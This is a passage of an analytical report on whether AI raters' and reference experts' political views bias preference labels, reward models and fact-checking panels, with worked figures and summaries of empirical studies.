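It is hard to establish how often real reference answers lean this way. In *Analysis of the Political Viewpoint of Policy Statements From Professional Medical Organizations*, researchers used GPT-4, an AI model, to classify 1,592 policy statements from six respected American medical bodies. About a third of the statements (529) matched a set of political values. Of these, 516 were liberal or probably liberal, including all 69 from the American Academy of Pediatrics.

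The figure is suggestive, but it doesn't measure error. Policy statements make recommendations, which can rest on accurate facts and still appeal mainly to one party. An AI model also decided which statements counted as liberal, and its classifications may be politically biased. A statement that firearms in the home raise the risk of suicide might be classified as liberal because liberals usually make it, whether or not the evidence supports it. Political balance is therefore a poor test of a reference answer. If the evidence on a question favours one side, a panel that chooses a position midway between the two will be wrong.

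### Telling a biased rater from a slanted reference

Experts can take the same bias tests as raters, and some of these tests work even when no one knows the true answer. The simplest is to change a political detail that should make no difference. A company could ask its experts whether a study's design supports a conclusion about background checks, and randomly show half of them the study with its result reversed. If left-leaning and right-leaning experts grade the design alike in both versions, the company has some reason to trust their judgments of such studies. If their grades depend on which result they saw, the company has found political bias in the people who supply its reference answers.

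Removing details works similarly. Experts can judge a claim without its author's name, or a drug trial without the drug's name, as in Levin and colleagues' experiment. When they must assess the conclusion itself, they can first grade the method with the result hidden, and commit to that grade before seeing the result. Borjas and Breznau had similar grades for the immigration data, because other researchers in the experiment had reviewed each team's modelling strategy without knowing whose it was. Teams with strong views on either side received lower scores than moderate teams.

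Blinding sometimes removes useful information by hiding a name. An economist with a record of fabricating data deserves extra suspicion, and an anonymous statement hides that record. A change in ratings after blinding shows that the name mattered, but not whether it should have. Javdani and Chang tried to answer that question by comparing specialists with non-specialists.

The psychologist Philip Tetlock tested accuracy directly by collecting forecasts from 284 experts on politics and economics over about two decades and comparing them with what happened. The experts did little better than simple rules of thumb, and their accuracy depended much less on their political leaning than on how they thought. Experts who drew on many ideas and revised their views did better than those who explained everything with one big idea.

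A company could ask both its raters and its reference experts for probabilities and score them with the Brier score, which is the squared difference between the forecast and the outcome (1 if the event happened, 0 if it did not). Lower scores are better. Suppose the experts say there is an 80% chance that a state's homicide rate will fall next year and a rater says 40%. If the rate falls, the experts score (0.8 − 1)² = 0.04 and the rater scores (0.4 − 1)² = 0.36. If it doesn't fall, the scores are 0.64 and 0.16. The company would need to average the scores over many questions to see who is more accurate, because one question gives almost no evidence. It could also check the forecasts for political lean. If the experts give outcomes that favour the left an average chance of 70% and only half of those outcomes happen, the experts lean left by 20 points on those questions.

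Many contested questions are about causes, which can't be determined from outcomes alone. For example, homicides could fall after a background-check law because the economy improved. It is better to have experts forecast whether homicides will fall further in that state than in similar states without the law, or what a large study already under way will find. Such forecasts take months or years to score, so they suit a periodic audit of the experts better than daily checks of raters.

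For some claims, a company can check the records instead of relying on expert opinion. The number of cities in which crime rose, or the unemployment rate in a given month, comes from published counts that both sides can inspect. The company can also use the pattern of raters' errors to decide which reference answers to recheck first. If left-leaning and right-leaning raters both reject an answer that the reference calls correct, political bias is an unlikely explanation, and the reference may be out of date, as one of Stein and colleagues' 20 claims turned out to be. If only one side rejects it, the cause could lie with that side or with the experts, and blinded judgments and original records are worth the expense.

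## Do the findings hold for people who rate AI answers?

Most people in the experiments described so far spent a few minutes judging headlines or small tables. People who rate AI answers for a living read longer texts, often two side by side, follow written instructions and repeat the task many times. Some of these differences should weaken political bias, and others may strengthen it. Researchers have studied how people label political text, how partisans react to AI fact-checks and whether trained models lean left or right. They have rarely asked people whose politics are known whether an AI system's answer is factually correct.

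### How the work differs

A headline makes one claim, but an AI answer about a gun law may make ten, two or three of which favour a political side. Raters who mark each claim separately, as WebGPT's did, are less able to let one unwelcome claim decide the whole rating than raters who give the answer a single score. Kunda argued that people need a reasonable-looking justification to reach the conclusion they want, and a long answer nearly always gives a hostile rater one, such as an omission or a clumsy sentence.

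AI answers carry no party label, and they name no newspaper unless they cite one. The lack of labels alone is unlikely to remove the bias, since Gawronski and colleagues found it in claims shown without a source.

A rater's politics can affect the choice between two answers only if the answers differ politically. Two answers from the same model may agree about the gun law and differ only in detail or clarity. The large effects worked out earlier for paired comparisons therefore apply only to pairs that disagree on the contested point, and such pairs may be a small share of a project's work.

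Many raters also live outside the country whose politics they are judging. Nearly half of the InstructGPT raters who answered OpenAI's survey were Filipino or Bangladeshi. Someone in Manila has little reason to defend the Republican Party's position on guns, but may still be biased. *In Crowd Veritas* (2025) reports on crowd workers who judged the truth of statements linked to American and Australian parties. Neither the workers' own politics nor whether a statement matched their side had a detectable effect on their errors. Yet they overrated statements linked to the Australian Labor Party, which most of them probably knew little about. Draws and colleagues, using similar statements, did find a slight lean towards those that suited the workers' politics, so the effect is probably small in this kind of work.

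### People who label political text

In *Whose truth is it anyway?*, the largest controlled study of political labelling, van der Velden, Loecherbach and colleagues (2025) asked about 2,000 people in the Netherlands and 2,000 in the United States what position a party was taking in a sentence. Participants did not judge whether the sentence was true.

Some participants read clear sentences, such as Republicans saying that immigration should be made more difficult. Others read vague ones, such as Republicans saying that many immigrants are crossing the border. The researchers also randomly replaced the party's name with "X" for some participants. Everyone chose among "in favor", "against", "no stance" and "don't know".

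Nearly everyone read the clear sentences correctly, whatever their politics. In the Netherlands, each step between a participant and the party on an 11-point left–right scale changed the chance of a correct answer by only about a fifth of a percentage point. The American data showed no effect either.

Most people read a stance, usually a negative one, into vague sentences that literally express none. Political distance made a difference of about ten percentage points in the Netherlands and five in the United States, but the effects ran in opposite directions, and each appeared under only one of the study's two ways of scoring answers. People who knew more about politics were more likely to be correct in the Netherlands but less likely in the United States.

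In the planned analysis, hiding the party's name did not reduce the effect of political distance in either country. In an unplanned analysis, hiding the name did help people read vague sentences. Vagueness lowered the chance of a correct answer by 45 points when participants saw the party's name and by 30 points when they did not. Participants who saw the name probably used what they knew about the party to fill in what the sentence left out. That is a sensible way to guess a party's position, but the task was to report what the sentence said.

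Part of rating an AI answer is a reading task of this kind. The results suggest that politics will hardly affect how raters check whether a cited study says what the answer claims, as long as the study states its finding clearly. The earlier experiments found bias in a different task, deciding whether a study is right.

Other work on labelling has found larger differences between political groups. *When Conservatives See Red but Liberals Feel Blue* (2025) found that labels on American images and Dutch texts differed significantly by both gender and political identity on a range of tasks. *Unpacking the Eye of the Beholder* (2026) treats such disagreement as a genuine difference in how people evaluate things, which researchers should model instead of correcting as error. That makes sense when raters judge whether a photograph of a protest looks threatening, but less sense when they judge the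 unemployment rate, because a rater who says that it rose when it fell has made a mistake.

Ratings of long answers mix questions of fact with questions of judgment. OpenAI's instructions for InstructGPT counted an answer as truthful only if it was accurate and did not mislead. Raters can check records to see whether unemployment fell, but deciding whether an answer misleads by leaving out the cause takes some judgment. Some researchers choose their raters with such judgments in mind. For *Investigating Vaccine Buyer's Remorse*, Stanley, Datta and colleagues (2026) paid 201 people to label YouTube comments for signs that the writer regretted a COVID-19 vaccination. They considered the topic subjective and politicized, so they had a Democrat, a Republican and an independent label every comment.

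### What written instructions can do

*Diverse Perspectives Can Mitigate Political Bias in Crowdsourced Content Moderation* (Thebault-Spieker, Venkatagiri and colleagues, 2023) came closer to the conditions of paid work. The researchers told workers on Mechanical Turk that a real website was banning political content and needed help finding it. Each worker sorted ten tweets into political and non-political, all from accounts that Twitter had linked to a Russian disinformation campaign. Some workers answered only the question "Is this political?", while others applied Twitter's official policy.

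A worker's party had no significant effect on the chance of sorting a tweet correctly. The written policy also seemed to make the groups' judgments more alike. The table shows how often a tweet that workers called political was political according to two trained researchers.

| Workers | Bare question | Twitter's policy |
|---|---|---|
| Democrats | 72% | 78% |
| Republicans | 81% | 79% |
| Others | 63% | 81% |

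Thebault-Spieker and colleagues did not test this narrowing statistically, and the exclusions they list would leave 281 of their 627 recruits, not the 468 they report. The narrowing is therefore tentative evidence at most, though it fits the earlier finding that raters do better when they are told exactly what to look for.

As a whole, the workers sorted tweets aimed at conservatives correctly 83% to 84% of the time, but tweets aimed at liberals only 69% to 73% of the time. A filter trained on their labels would have treated tweets aimed at the two sides unequally, even though the workers' own party made no significant difference.

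### Partisans rating AI answers

Sean Westwood, Justin Grimmer and Andrew Hall have come closest to observing partisans rate AI answers. According to Stanford's business school, they put 30 political questions to 24 models from eight companies and had more than 10,000 Americans rate the answers' political slant. On 18 of the questions, people saw nearly all of the models' answers as left-leaning.

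Hall gives more detail in *AI's Political Architecture*, an essay in his newsletter, Free Systems. Republicans saw more left-wing slant than Democrats did, but Democrats also saw it in three of the five major models he discusses. When participants rated the quality of the answers, each party rated answers slanted its own way higher than the other party did. Both parties, and independents, gave their highest ratings to answers without a slant.

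This shows that partisans rate AI answers differently even when the answers carry no party label or news outlet's name. It also suggests that the difference has limits, since people did not prefer answers that flattered their side over balanced ones. But that result may be partly circular, because people tend not to notice a slant they share, and someone who agreed with an answer might have called it both balanced and good.

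The study provides little evidence about how people judge correctness, because its questions were about values, such as whether the United States should abolish the death penalty, and Hall stresses that they have no right answer. A rater can prefer a balanced answer about the death penalty and still be too quick to accept a false figure about executions.

### How partisans respond to AI fact-checks

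In experiments on AI fact-checking, participants judge a headline after an AI system has told them whether it is true, rather than judging the AI's answer itself. The results therefore show how readily people of different politics accept a fluent AI answer. In *On the Effectiveness of Fact Checking Information from Politically Congruent and Incongruent Large Language Models* (He, Horne and Nevo, 2026), 705 Americans rated their trust in eight political headlines, questioned a chatbot about each one and rated the headlines again.

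The researchers built two chatbots on OpenAI's GPT-5.1. One searched left-leaning outlets and had instructions to reflect left-leaning principles, and the other did the same for the right. Each reply opened with a verdict of "True", "False" or "Unverifiable". Participants all used both chatbots in the first experiment and chose one in the second. The table shows the average change in trust on a five-point scale.

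| Headline and verdict | Everyone used both | People chose one |
|---|---|---|
| True headline, chatbot said "True" | +0.93 | +1.09 |
| True headline, chatbot said "False" | −0.96 | −1.02 |
| False headline, chatbot said "False" | −0.78 | −0.85 |
| False headline, chatbot said "True" | +0.45 | +0.27 |

People moved towards the chatbot's verdict whether or not it was right. The political match between person and chatbot hardly changed what people believed. Its one clear effect came in the first experiment, where people's trust in a true headline from the other side rose less when a chatbot they saw as politically distant rated it true. People did care about the match, since 89% of liberals picked the left-leaning chatbot and 64% of conservatives the right-leaning one when given the choice. The study had no group that rated the headlines twice without a chatbot, so some of the movement may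 come from participants doing what they thought the researchers expected.

*AI Credibility Signals Outrank Institutions and Engagement in Shaping News Perception (2025)* also found that verdicts affected judgments more than politics did. Participants rated headlines with accuracy labels from ChatGPT. The published statistics imply that the label explained about a third of the variation in perceived accuracy, while participants' politics, alone or through its interaction with the label, explained about 1%.

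If raters accept AI answers this readily, raters from opposing parties will disagree less about them than partisans do about headlines, and both sides will miss the same errors. But raters have more reason to be sceptical than people who use the answers to learn, because their task is to find fault.

Acceptance of AI fact-checks can differ by party. University of Colorado Boulder (2026) describes experiments in two countries in which AI fact-checks reduced belief in false news more than human ones did, but mainly among progressives, while conservatives reacted about equally to both. Renault, Mosleh and Rand (2026), in *@Grok Is This True?*, showed fact-checks by two AI systems to 1,592 Americans. When participants knew which system had written the fact-check, reactions to Grok, the chatbot from Elon Musk's company xAI, split along party lines, but reactions to Perplexity did not. A developer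 comparing its own model with a rival's therefore has good reason to hide the names from raters.

### Reward models that lean left

Some researchers have looked for political bias in the reward models that developers train on ratings. *On the Relationship between Truth and Political Bias in Language Models* (Fulay, Brannon and colleagues, 2024) used 13,855 pairs of statements, each with one left-leaning and one right-leaning statement on the same topic. Three publicly available reward models, all trained on ordinary human preferences, gave the left-leaning statements higher scores on average.

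Those preferences reflected many qualities besides truth, including helpfulness and politeness. Fulay and colleagues therefore trained new reward models only to score true statements above false ones. They used four datasets, of which three were existing collections of questions and facts on subjects such as science, and the fourth was 4,000 obvious facts and falsehoods written by AI models. They trained models of three sizes on each dataset, and in 11 of the 12 combinations the models still favoured left-leaning statements. Larger models usually leaned further left.

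The study can't show that raters pass their politics on to models. The truthfulness datasets contained almost nothing political (about 2% of one and under 1% of the others), and Fulay and colleagues removed the political items they found. They also tested whether superficial features, such as how often true and left-leaning statements use the word "not", could explain the lean. A simple model that learned only short word sequences reproduced the pattern for the AI-written facts but not for the other three datasets. The cause of the rest of the lean is unknown. Each reward model began as a language model already trained on a large body of text, so it may have learned there to associate left-leaning statements with true ones.

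The lean also varied by topic, with both kinds of reward model favouring the left on climate and labor unions and the right on taxes. The test statements were political positions, so a higher score for a left-leaning one doesn't mean the model would accept a false claim that suits the left.

The three public reward models can't show whether raters' politics caused the models' lean, because they differed in size, training data and training method. To find out, researchers would have to change only the raters.

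### What developers disclose about raters

OpenAI's WebGPT paper (2021) and InstructGPT paper (2022) describe the raters' education and instructions, but the InstructGPT survey results don't include political views. The public knows about Google's instructions to Gemini's raters largely from the press reports mentioned earlier.

More recently, OpenAI and Anthropic, the developer of Claude, have published their own studies of political bias. Both companies put political questions to their models and use their own AI models instead of human raters to grade the answers, Free Systems reports. OpenAI distinguishes five kinds of bias, and Anthropic, whose stated goal is "even-handedness", has released its test for others to use. Hall objects that a model may be unable to detect a bias it shares, and that AI grades often differ from Americans' views of the same answers.

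An AI grader doesn't remove raters' politics from the process if the developer trained it on their ratings. Their politics become harder to detect, because the grader has no party affiliation to check. The two companies' tests measure slant rather than correctness, and an even-handed answer can still give the wrong unemployment rate.

It would help to know how many raters judge each contested factual answer, whether they must look claims up, what they may do when they lack the expertise, and roughly how they divide politically. Few raters would want to tell their employer how they vote, but an outside body could collect this information anonymously and publish only totals.

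### From a rater's politics to a model's answers

Three things must happen for raters' politics to change what an AI system says about a contested fact. Researchers have evidence for each, but part of each argument rests on inference.

| Step | What researchers have shown | What remains an inference |
|---|---|---|
| Politics shifts the rating | People accept congenial headlines and research claims more readily, and partisans rate the quality of AI answers on value questions differently | Raters who follow a developer's instructions judge the correctness of AI answers differently by party |
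| The shift reaches the label | Labels on political images and text vary with the labeller's politics | The variation survives a developer's checks and the combining of several ratings |
| The label changes the model | Preference training moves models towards answers that raters prefer, and several reward models lean left | Raters' politics caused some of that lean, or changes what models say about contested facts |

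If all three inferences are right, a lean of realistic size would usually weaken training towards the truth rather than reverse it. In the standard kind of reward model, the gap between two answers' scores depends on the share p of raters who prefer the first:

score gap = ln(p / (1 − p))

The averages from Pfänder and Altay's meta-analysis implied that a rater picks the correct answer about 86% of the time when it fits the rater's politics and about 70% of the time when it does not. If every rater leaned the same way politically, the correct answer would lead by 1.82 in log-odds in the first case and 0.85 in the second. Training would still favour the correct answer in both cases, but less than half as strongly in the second.

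The smaller lead is easier to overturn. Suppose the incorrect answer is better written, and raters give it one extra point for that. The correct answer still wins by 0.82 when it suits their politics, but loses by 0.15 when it doesn't. So a political lean could lead raters to choose a well-written false answer only when the truth goes against their politics, even though they would prefer the correct answer in both cases if the writing were equally good.

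### An experiment that would fill the gap

A direct test would use questions that public records can settle, such as whether a state's homicide count fell in a given year, so that no expert's politics affects the reference answers. Researchers would prepare a correct and an incorrect AI answer to each, equal in length and polish. Correct answers would favour each party equally often, and neutral questions would serve as a comparison. The raters would be Democrats and Republicans who had stated their beliefs about each topic weeks earlier. They would work over many sessions for ordinary pay, following a real developer's instructions. Some would have to search for evidence, and others would judge from memory.

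That would show whether the bias exists in this kind of work, and whether prior beliefs account for it. To see whether it reaches the model, the researchers would train one reward model on the Democrats' ratings and another on the Republicans', from the same starting model, and then use each to train a copy of the same AI system. Any lean in the starting model would affect both copies, so it could not cause a difference between them. Two sets of ratings always differ somewhat by chance, so the researchers would also split all the ratings at random and repeat the training. Raters' politics affects the model only if the two party-trained systems differ more on new factual questions than the two trained on random splits do.

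The rating stage is feasible. Researchers would need about 200 comparisons for an 80% chance of detecting a 16-point gap between congenial and uncongenial pairs, and about 3,400 for a four-point gap. At WebGPT's pace of ten minutes each, 3,400 comparisons would take some 560 hours. The real numbers would be higher because one person's ratings tend to be similar, so they provide less information than the same number of ratings from different people.

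A developer could get a first estimate for much less. It already holds thousands of ratings, some on contested questions, and would only need an outside body to survey its raters about their politics and link the replies, without names, to those ratings. Comparing left-leaning and right-leaning raters would not require reference answers.

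## How a panel's political mix changes the final label

Companies can also reduce political bias by changing how they combine ratings. A rater panel is the group whose judgments a project combines into one label, usually by taking the average or majority view. Combining ratings nearly eliminates some errors but can make others more certain.

### What averaging removes

Raters make random errors when they misread a sentence or get tired, and these push ratings up about as often as down. If one rater's random error is typically 10 points on a 100-point scale, the average of n independent raters is typically off by 10/√n points, or 2 points for a panel of 25. Political errors push everyone on one side the same way, so hiring more people from that side doesn't shrink them. If raters on the left score an answer 8 points too high and raters on the right score it 8 points too low, a large panel's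 error is:

political error = (share on the left − share on the right) × 8

An all-left panel scores the answer 8 points too high, a panel that is 70% left and 30% right scores it 3.2 points too high, and an evenly split panel scores it correctly. The even panel is correct only if both sides lean equally far in opposite directions. If the right leaned only 4 points, the even panel would still score the answer 2 points too high.

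Balancing a panel politically does not correct errors that both sides share. In Maguire and colleagues' experiment, most people in both parties misread the same table about dry coughs, so a balanced panel of them would almost certainly give the wrong label.

### The same claims before three panels

In the table, participants in Stein and colleagues' first study who received a flat fee, with no bonus for accuracy, stand in for raters. The table shows the share of a large panel that would accept an average claim of each kind if its members judged independently and accepted claims at the same rates as those participants. "Congenial" means congenial to the larger group on the panel.

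| Claim | All from one side | 70% and 30% | Evenly split |
|---|---|---|---|
| True, congenial | 68% | 60% | 54% |
| True, uncongenial | 40% | 48% | 54% |
| False, congenial | 52% | 44% | 39% |
| False, uncongenial | 26% | 34% | 39% |

A majority of the one-sided panel accepts the false claim that suits its side and rejects the true claim that does not. The 70/30 panel rejects the false claims, but it also rejects the true claim that does not suit its majority, because only 48% accept it. The evenly split panel labels all four claims correctly. On these figures, a panel wrongly rejects a true claim once more than about 64% of its members come from the side the claim does not suit, and wrongly accepts a false claim once about 92% come from the side it suits.

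True claims are more likely to be mislabelled here because the participants were sceptical and accepted fewer than half of all claims. If every acceptance rate were seven points higher, the 70/30 panel would accept the true uncongenial claim (55%) but also the false congenial one (51%). The evenly split panel would still label both correctly. Raters who tend to trust fluent AI answers might therefore accept false congenial claims more often.

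Small panels are less reliable than the table suggests. The next table gives the chance that a majority accepts a true claim when panelists come at random either from an evenly split pool or only from the side that dislikes the claim.

| Raters | Evenly split pool | Only the side that dislikes the claim |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 54% | 40% |
| 25 | 66% | 15% |
| 101 | 79% | 2% |

Adding raters makes the balanced panel's labels more accurate, but only slowly, because its majority for a true claim is just four points, so it needs many raters. Adding raters to the one-sided panel quickly makes its labels less accurate. Collecting more ratings from the same workforce in response to disagreement can therefore increase confidence in a wrong label.

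These are averages over 20 claims that few people knew anything about, and the sides would have disagreed more on some claims than on others. Real raters who look things up should do better. A balanced panel will also choose the wrong label when one side is much surer of a falsehood than the other side is of the truth.

### One rater per answer

Many preference-training projects collect only one or two ratings per answer, so no majority can outvote a single rater. The label on a true claim then depends on who happens to rate it. In the example, a rater accepts the claim 68% of the time if it suits their politics and 40% of the time if it doesn't. Hiring equal numbers of raters from each side doesn't make the individual labels any more reliable.

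A politically balanced workforce can still help a reward model, which learns from thousands of ratings at once. As calculated earlier, participants without a bonus would pick a true claim over a false one about 41% of the time when only the false one suited their politics, and about 78% of the time when only the true one did. A workforce from one side would thus teach the model to prefer some false claims. An evenly split workforce would pick the true claim about 60% of the time whichever side it suited, so training would favour the truth. That preference is small, about 0.4 in log-odds, and a better-written false answer could outweigh it.

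Balancing the workforce politically works only if the company assigns answers to raters at random. If raters choose their tasks, questions about guns may go mostly to people with strong views on guns, and the ratings on that topic may lean to one side even though the workforce as a whole does not.

### Lay panels compared with fact-checkers

In *Scaling up fact-checking using the wisdom of crowds*, Allen, Arechar and colleagues (2021) tested politically balanced panels on 207 news articles that Facebook's algorithms had flagged for checking. They asked 1,128 Americans from Mechanical Turk to each rate 20 articles after reading only the headline and opening lines. Three professional fact-checkers researched every article, spending up to half an hour on each.

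The fact-checkers' ratings correlated with one another at 0.62 on average, and all three gave the same verdict on only 49% of the articles. When participants saw the publisher's name, the average rating from a panel of 22 people, balanced by party, correlated with the fact-checkers' average at 0.66. A balanced panel of 26 would rate a randomly chosen true article above a randomly chosen untrue one 86% of the time, or 83% without the publisher's name. This rate was at least 90% for articles on which the fact-checkers agreed and between 74% and 78% for the rest.

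Allen and colleagues conclude that a small balanced panel can match professionals. But their comparison favors the panel because they compared its ratings with the average of three fact-checkers, which is steadier than any one person's ratings. A fourth fact-checker who agreed with the three as much as they agreed with each other would have had a correlation of about 0.72 with their average, higher than the panel's 0.66. Resnick and colleagues also interpret the result more cautiously, saying that such panels approached but did not match a single journalist.

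In their own experiment, Resnick and colleagues found that lay panels did better when they did more work. Panels that read the whole article could beat one journalist but not two. Panels that reviewed links collected by others could beat two but not three, and panels whose members searched for evidence themselves could beat three. *Remove, Reduce, Inform* (2022), a paper on what people want platforms to do about misleading posts, calls the finding from these data the most positive of several results. In the experiment on climate articles described earlier, three journalists agreed with scientists more closely than panels of up to 25 freelance workers did.

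Political mix mattered less in Allen and colleagues' data than the worked example suggests. Democrats agreed with the fact-checkers more than Republicans did, but a panel of 26 Democrats was not significantly better than a balanced panel of 26. Nearly half of the articles were not political, which probably reduced the effect of party. Using only Democrats roughly halved the number of people needed to match the fact-checkers' agreement with one another, but if the fact-checkers lean left, part of that agreement reflects a shared lean. Choosing people who scored higher on political knowledge or analytic thinking reduced the number by about as much, so a company could save money without choosing raters by party.

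Allen and colleagues argue that partisans who tried to manipulate the ratings would probably do so on both sides, so their efforts would cancel out in a balanced panel. They add that this depends on America's two parties being about equal in size. Elsewhere, a majority could rate falsehoods about a minority as true, and matching the panel to the population would not prevent it.

### Which traits to balance

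Party may not be the best trait to balance. Draws and colleagues followed an exploratory analysis with a new study of 302 American workers, registering their predictions in advance. They did not find that workers overrated statements from their own party. However, the more a worker liked the politician who made a statement, the more they overrated its truth (a correlation of 0.25). Workers who were more confident in their judgments made larger errors.

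Analytic thinking did not predict errors in this study. Stronger belief in science did predict them, but in the opposite direction to what the researchers expected and only after they controlled for other traits, so it is a weak basis for choosing raters. Workers in general overrated truthfulness by about a third of a point on a scale from −1 to 1. Balancing a panel politically would not correct that error, since every group could share it.

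Party was also only a loose guide to opinion in this sample. Of the 302 workers, 53% called themselves Democrats and 27% Republicans, yet 53% supported a wall on the southern border and 84% wanted more environmental regulation. A panel with equal numbers of these Democrats and Republicans could still lean heavily one way on the environment. A company could balance panels topic by topic if it asked raters for their views, although few may want to answer.

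### Partisans who look for the other side's errors

Balancing a panel is meant to cancel out partisan motives, but those motives may also be useful. In *Harnessing Partisan Motives to Combat Misinformation*, a working paper that has not been peer reviewed, Martel, Allen and colleagues argue that wanting to be accurate and wanting to help one's side can work together, since both give people a reason to report false claims from the other side.

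Researchers showed 2,380 Americans a page of 80 headlines and asked them to flag any they thought false and explain why. About three in ten flagged nothing. The researchers split the participants into two halves, one more politically motivated than the other, based on hostility to the other party, strength of opinion and political knowledge.

| | Less motivated half | More motivated half |
|---|---|---|
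| Flags written | 5,305 | 10,259 |
| Flags on false headlines | 61.5% | 77% |

The more motivated half was more biased, with a larger share of its flags going to headlines favouring the other party. It was also more accurate. Political knowledge could explain some of that accuracy, but the results were similar when the researchers looked at hostility and strength of opinion separately.

They then examined the first six months of Community Notes, the system through which users of X (then Twitter) write and rate corrections to posts. Two fact-checkers assessed 461 posts that users had flagged as misleading. Of the flags, 67% were on false posts from the other side, 16% on true posts from the other side, 12% on false posts from the user's own side, and 5% on true posts from the user's own side. The fact-checkers therefore agreed with about 81% of flags against the other side and 71% of flags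 against the user's own side. Politically extreme users submitted about twice as many flags as moderates, and their flags were as accurate.

The study looked only at posts that someone had flagged, so it can't show how many false posts each side left alone. But the pattern suggests that a panel from one side would catch many errors and tend to miss those that favor its own side. The gun-ban experiment suggested that the rater most likely to check an answer's figures is one who dislikes its conclusion. On a 70/30 panel, that rater may be in the minority and lose the vote. A company could still use what these raters find by asking for a reason with each rejection and having someone check any reason that cites evidence, however the majority voted.

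Letting raters from opposing parties talk may also help. In *Interactive Crowdsourcing to Fact-Check Politicians* (2023), Espina Mairal, Bustos and colleagues asked 180 Argentinians to judge 20 statements by politicians, five true and five false from each side. Some then discussed their disagreements with a supporter of the same party, others with a supporter of the opposing party, and the rest worked on an unrelated task. When everyone judged the statements again, only those who had talked to an opponent were more accurate than those who had talked to no one. A second experiment with 240 people, in which participants saw others' answers, gave the same result for individuals and for groups that decided by majority.

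Participants talked about each disagreement for at most a minute, in front of a research assistant, so the arguments had little time to turn hostile. Raters who discuss an answer are also no longer independent, and one persuasive person can mislead a whole panel. That risk is smaller if raters record a first judgment before they talk, as these participants did.

### Rules that require agreement across camps

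Under simple majority voting, the larger political side can decide the label, which Martel and colleagues call a risk of "tyranny of the majority". *Algorithmic Intervention Decreases Polarization in Content Moderation* (Bertani, Mohammadi and Yasseri, 2026) reports that Community Notes originally also relied on vote share, classing a note as helpful if at least 84% of raters marked it so. At the end of February 2022, Twitter replaced this with a bridging rule, which publishes a note only when people who usually disagree both find it helpful.

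The system does not ask raters for their politics. It infers who disagrees with whom from past ratings, where "helpful" counts as 1, "somewhat helpful" as 0.5 and "not helpful" as 0. Andreou and Sirivianos (2026), in *Two Fault Lines*, describe the model at its core:

predicted rating = overall average + rater's leniency + note's helpfulness + (rater's position × note's position)

A position is a number on a line, positive for one camp and negative for the other. The last term raises the predicted rating when the rater and the note are on the same side and lowers it when they are not. It accounts for the support a note gets from its own camp, so the helpfulness term measures support that doesn't depend on viewpoint. The main condition for publishing a note is a helpfulness of at least 0.40.

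In an invented example, 75 raters from one camp (position +1) and 25 from the other (position −1) judge two notes. Each note gets 84 "helpful" ratings and 16 "not helpful" ones. The overall average term is 0.35, and all raters are equally lenient.

| | Note A | Note B |
|---|---|---|
| Larger camp marking it helpful | 63 of 75 (84%) | 75 of 75 (100%) |
| Smaller camp marking it helpful | 21 of 25 (84%) | 9 of 25 (36%) |
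| Note's position | 0 | 0.32 |
| Note's helpfulness | 0.49 | 0.33 |
| Old rule | Published | Published |
| Bridging rule | Published | Not published |

For Note B, the model reproduces the larger camp's rating as 0.35 + 0.33 + 0.32 = 1.00 and the smaller camp's as 0.35 + 0.33 − 0.32 = 0.36. The real system also penalises large values when it fits the model, five times as heavily for helpfulness as for position. This makes it more likely to attribute a note's support to viewpoint.

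Bertani and colleagues compared 8,805 notes from the months before and after the change. The positions of raters and notes became less sharply divided into two camps, including among people who took part in both periods. Contributors rated one another's notes negatively more often (39% of interactions, up from 32%), but these ratings followed camp lines less closely. Raters may have changed how they rated because X had told them about the new rule, but other changes to the platform could also have contributed.

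Whether the notes improved is less clear. Ten independent evaluators judged 160 of them, and the notes' average score rose from 15.5 to 28.8, a difference that could be due to chance. The evaluators were also judging whether the notes were helpful, rather than whether they were true.

### True but divisive answers

A bridging rule stops one political side from imposing its errors, but it leaves many notes without a final label. X publishes about 11% of all notes, according to Andreou and Sirivianos's count of data up to June 2026. *Community Notes* (2025), a study of the system across languages, cites a report by the Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group, that 74% of accurate notes correcting election misinformation did not win enough agreement. *Community Moderation and the New Epistemology of Fact Checking on Social Media* (2025) reports that notes on contentious political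 issues rarely reach consensus even when the facts are clear.

In the panel example, a rule requiring a majority of each camp would leave all four kinds of claim unlabelled. An average true claim would not be accepted, because 68% of one side accept it but only 40% of the other do. An average false claim would not be rejected, because 52% of the side it suits accept it. An evenly split panel deciding by simple majority would have labelled all four kinds correctly, though by narrow margins.

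Andreou and Sirivianos also found that raters disagree along more than one dimension. They fitted the model to 213 million ratings, giving each rater and note two positions instead of one. The first position corresponded to the political divide between left and right. The second was largely separate from the first, and they interpret it as trust in institutions such as health agencies and mainstream news. Including it improved predictions of ratings that were not used to fit the model.

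Among heavily rated notes on which left and right barely differed, X published 71.5% of those that were also neutral on the second line but only 11.7% of those furthest from neutral. Some of the unpublished notes may have been less helpful. Still, a panel balanced between Democrats and Republicans could consist almost entirely of people who trust public health agencies, or of people who don't, and that would change its labels on vaccines.

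Better sources can lead more raters to find a note helpful. Solovev and Pröllochs (2025), in *References to unbiased sources increase the helpfulness of community fact-checks*, studied 41,128 notes and 2.8 million ratings from October 2022 to June 2023. The odds that a rater found a note helpful were 2.33 times as high if it linked to an outside source. For example, if 30% of raters would have found a note helpful without a link, 50% would with one. Notes that linked to strongly biased sources, left or right, were rated less helpful than notes that linked to less biased ones.

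People who add links may also write better notes, so the links may not account for the whole difference. An AI developer could still apply the finding by showing raters a government table instead of an advocacy group's summary of the same figures. That should narrow disagreement between left-leaning and right-leaning raters, but it may not persuade those who distrust the government.

A developer that adopted a cross-camp rule would have to decide what to do with the answers the rule left unlabelled. Dropping them from preference training would remove human feedback on the contested facts where a model may need it most. Sending them to specialists, or checking them against public records where those exist, costs more but keeps them in the data and bases their labels on evidence.

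### Which panels each party accepts

People may reject a label because they distrust whoever produced it. In *Perceived legitimacy of layperson and expert content moderators*, Martel, Berinsky and colleagues (2025) asked 3,000 Americans to rate, from 1 to 7, the legitimacy of hypothetical panels that would decide whether social media posts were harmfully misleading. Participants imagined that they disagreed with the panel's decision, because legitimacy matters most then.

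| Panel | Average legitimacy |
|---|---|
| Three specialists in the subject | 4.17 |
| Three professional fact-checkers | 4.14 |
| Three journalists | 3.72 |
| Three laypeople, politically balanced | 3.61 |
| Three laypeople from a nationally representative pool | 3.45 |
| A computer algorithm | 2.97 |
| A coin flip | 2.78 |

Lay panels gained legitimacy when they had 30 members, when members had passed a test of news knowledge and reasoning, and when they could discuss the content. A politically balanced lay panel with all three features scored 4.15 for legitimacy, about the same as the specialists. Increasing the panel from 30 to 3,000 people did not make it more legitimate.

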